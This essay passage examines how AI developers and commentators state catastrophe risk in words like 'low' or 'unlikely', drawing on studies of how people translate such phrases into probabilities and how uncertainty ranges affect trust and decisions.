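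The change in wording shows that the company now considers the risk higher, but a reader can't tell how much higher without knowing the range of probabilities behind each word. If catastrophe means the death of everyone, "very low" could mean 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, but it could also mean one in 10 million, Price's rough limit for acceptable risk, or 800 expected deaths. A tenfold increase from one in 10 million to one in a million might still call for few new precautions. A rise from 1% to 3% would be much more serious, though smaller in relative terms.

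Readers who supply their own numbers may be far from what the company means. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier studies in which people translated such phrases into probabilities. "Very low chance" came out at 14% and "low chance" at 28%, each based on 27 answers. A company would be unlikely to release a model that it thought had a 28% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most readers would probably realise this, but they would then have to guess how much lower the intended figure was.

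Such words also depend on a comparison. Lina Khan called herself an optimist when she gave her P(doom) as 15% in a 2023 interview. That is optimistic compared with Irving's 50%, but terrifying compared with the roughly one in 10 million chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. If doom means extinction, it amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely". Someone who heard only that the head of a federal agency was an optimist about AI might conclude that she saw little need to prepare for a catastrophe, but her 15% estimate doesn't support that conclusion.

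A risk described as "low" in a system card could be low compared with the danger from other models, with what the company considers acceptable, or with the risks people accept when they fly. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by printing a probability range beside each such word, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, or by stating the highest probability it would still call "low".

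### Readers move the words towards the middle

Printing the definitions somewhere in a report does not ensure that readers will interpret the terms as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked just over 200 American volunteers to read sentences from a climate panel report and say what probability each one expressed. The volunteers consistently gave figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Their views on climate change also affected their answers.

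Putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and to one another. Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with more than 10,000 people across 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern. Including the range is worthwhile because it takes only a few extra characters.

A more recent study contains figures for individual phrases. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in Britain to translate five of the panel's terms:

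| Term | Official meaning | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 27% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 92% |

Typical answers fall within the official ranges for the three middle terms but not for the two at the ends. Someone who reads "exceptionally unlikely" as 5% thinks the event is at least five times as likely as the panel meant. Individual answers for that phrase ranged from 0 to 95%. The words are therefore least reliable for the probabilities that people most often give for catastrophes.

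### Trust in the number and in the person

Experts often hide their uncertainty because they fear the public will trust them less if they admit it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

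People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. The range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. The verbal statement reduced it more, but still only a little. A range shows readers how far the figure might be wrong, which they have to guess from "somewhat higher or lower".

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons report 11 studies in which a total of 4,806 participants predicted events, such as the results of sports matches, after hearing from an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were unsure of themselves, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range instead of a definite prediction. An adviser can therefore say "there is a 70% chance that the home team will win" without losing much respect, but may lose some by starting with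 "I'm not sure about this".

In a 2004 column in The Synergist, Sandman claimed that experts who admit uncertainty seem less competent but more trustworthy. He cited no particular study. Later experiments only partly support his claim, since van der Bles and colleagues found small losses of trust where Sandman would have predicted a gain.

In an experiment reported in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed sea-level forecasts to a representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans. People trusted scientists more when the forecast gave a best guess with both a best case and a worst case than when it gave a best guess alone. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. The gain from giving both cases disappeared when the scientists also said that nobody could predict the full damage, because storm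 surges are unpredictable.

The climate panel now publishes something similar to that last version about the ice sheets, giving a likely range and then admitting that the rise could be well outside it. Adding such an admission removed a gain in trust compared with a bare forecast, but a planner who has to protect a power station needs it. The result is therefore a reason to word the admission carefully rather than leave it out.

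These experiments used jobs figures, sports results and forecasts of sea level rise. In most of them, the participants had seen similar numbers before and knew roughly how large an ordinary error is. Nobody has that experience with P(doom), so readers may not see "10–90%" as a normal margin of error. The finding that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly may not apply to a range that wide.

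### What people pay for a "likely" prize

People might misread a phrase without acting any differently, so Bodenberger and Thommes also tested decisions. They recruited 200 people in Britain online, and each drew five lottery tickets that could pay £2. For every ticket, 149 participants saw the chance of winning as one of the panel's phrases, such as "likely", and 51 saw it as a number, such as 75%. All the participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The ticket was sold if a random offer was higher than that price, which gave them a reason to name what it was worth to them.

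At the middle and high probabilities, tickets seemed less valuable when the chance was stated in words rather than as a percentage. When Bodenberger and Thommes included only people who had translated the phrase roughly as intended, the "likely" group still asked for about 23 pence less than the 75% group, and the "about as likely as not" group about 14 pence less than the 50% group. Misreading alone therefore can't explain the difference. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute it to ambiguity aversion, since someone who reads "likely" as 75% still can't be sure that the speaker meant 75%.

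The evidence is not strong. Only 51 people saw numbers, so the 23 pence could plausibly be anything from 3 to 44. In the simplest comparison, with nobody excluded, the differences at 50% and 75% would each arise by chance about 8% of the time. The restricted comparison showed no reliable difference at 1%, 25% or 99%.

The tickets also offered only gains. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier work in which people disliked ambiguity when they had a moderate or high probability of gaining, but not necessarily when the probability was low or when they stood to lose. A catastrophe is an improbable loss, so this study doesn't show that people value protection less when the catastrophe is called "unlikely" than when they are given a figure.

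### Rare and severe events

Few experiments deal with anything like a rare catastrophe, and none of those above asked about human extinction. The most relevant findings come from studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews. Several found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, and other work found that they take it to mean a lower probability when the event is rarer. Readers may therefore take "a small chance of rain" to mean a higher probability than "a small chance of an earthquake", and "a small chance of a deadly earthquake" to mean a higher probability than "a small chance of a tremor".

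For extinction, the two effects act in opposite directions, and the studies don't show which is stronger. A company that calls the risk of catastrophe "low" can't tell how readers will interpret the word from how they interpret "a low chance of delays".

In the lottery experiment, even a precise and correctly understood 1% didn't lead most people to act as if the chance was one in a hundred. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £2 is worth 2 pence on average, but people who saw "1%" asked for 75 pence, and people who saw "exceptionally unlikely" asked for 76. Part of the gap probably comes from the small stakes and the unfamiliar way of naming a price. People with better numerical skills asked for less. For small probabilities, it may also help to give a comparison, such as a familiar risk of the same size.

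Using a number instead of a phrase can also change what people focus on. Bodenberger and Thommes describe earlier research which found that "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, while even a small percentage makes them think about it happening. "A 5% chance of catastrophe" and "catastrophe is unlikely" can therefore leave very different impressions, even on people who would agree that both are true.

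When people hear two estimates of a danger, they tend to give more weight to the higher one. The economist Kip Viscusi reported this in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), based on a survey in which people received conflicting estimates of an environmental health risk. If someone heard estimates of 1% and 20% for a catastrophe and gave the higher one 70% of the weight, they would act on a probability of about 14% instead of the average, 10.5%.

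This could be a bias or a deliberate choice to give extra weight to the worst case. It could also reflect suspicion that the person with the lower figure has a motive to understate the risk. The risks in Viscusi's survey were more ordinary than extinction, so the size of the effect may be different for extinction. But if the effect carries over, a speaker who says "somewhere between 1% and 20%" to sound modest may alarm an audience more than one who says "about 10%".
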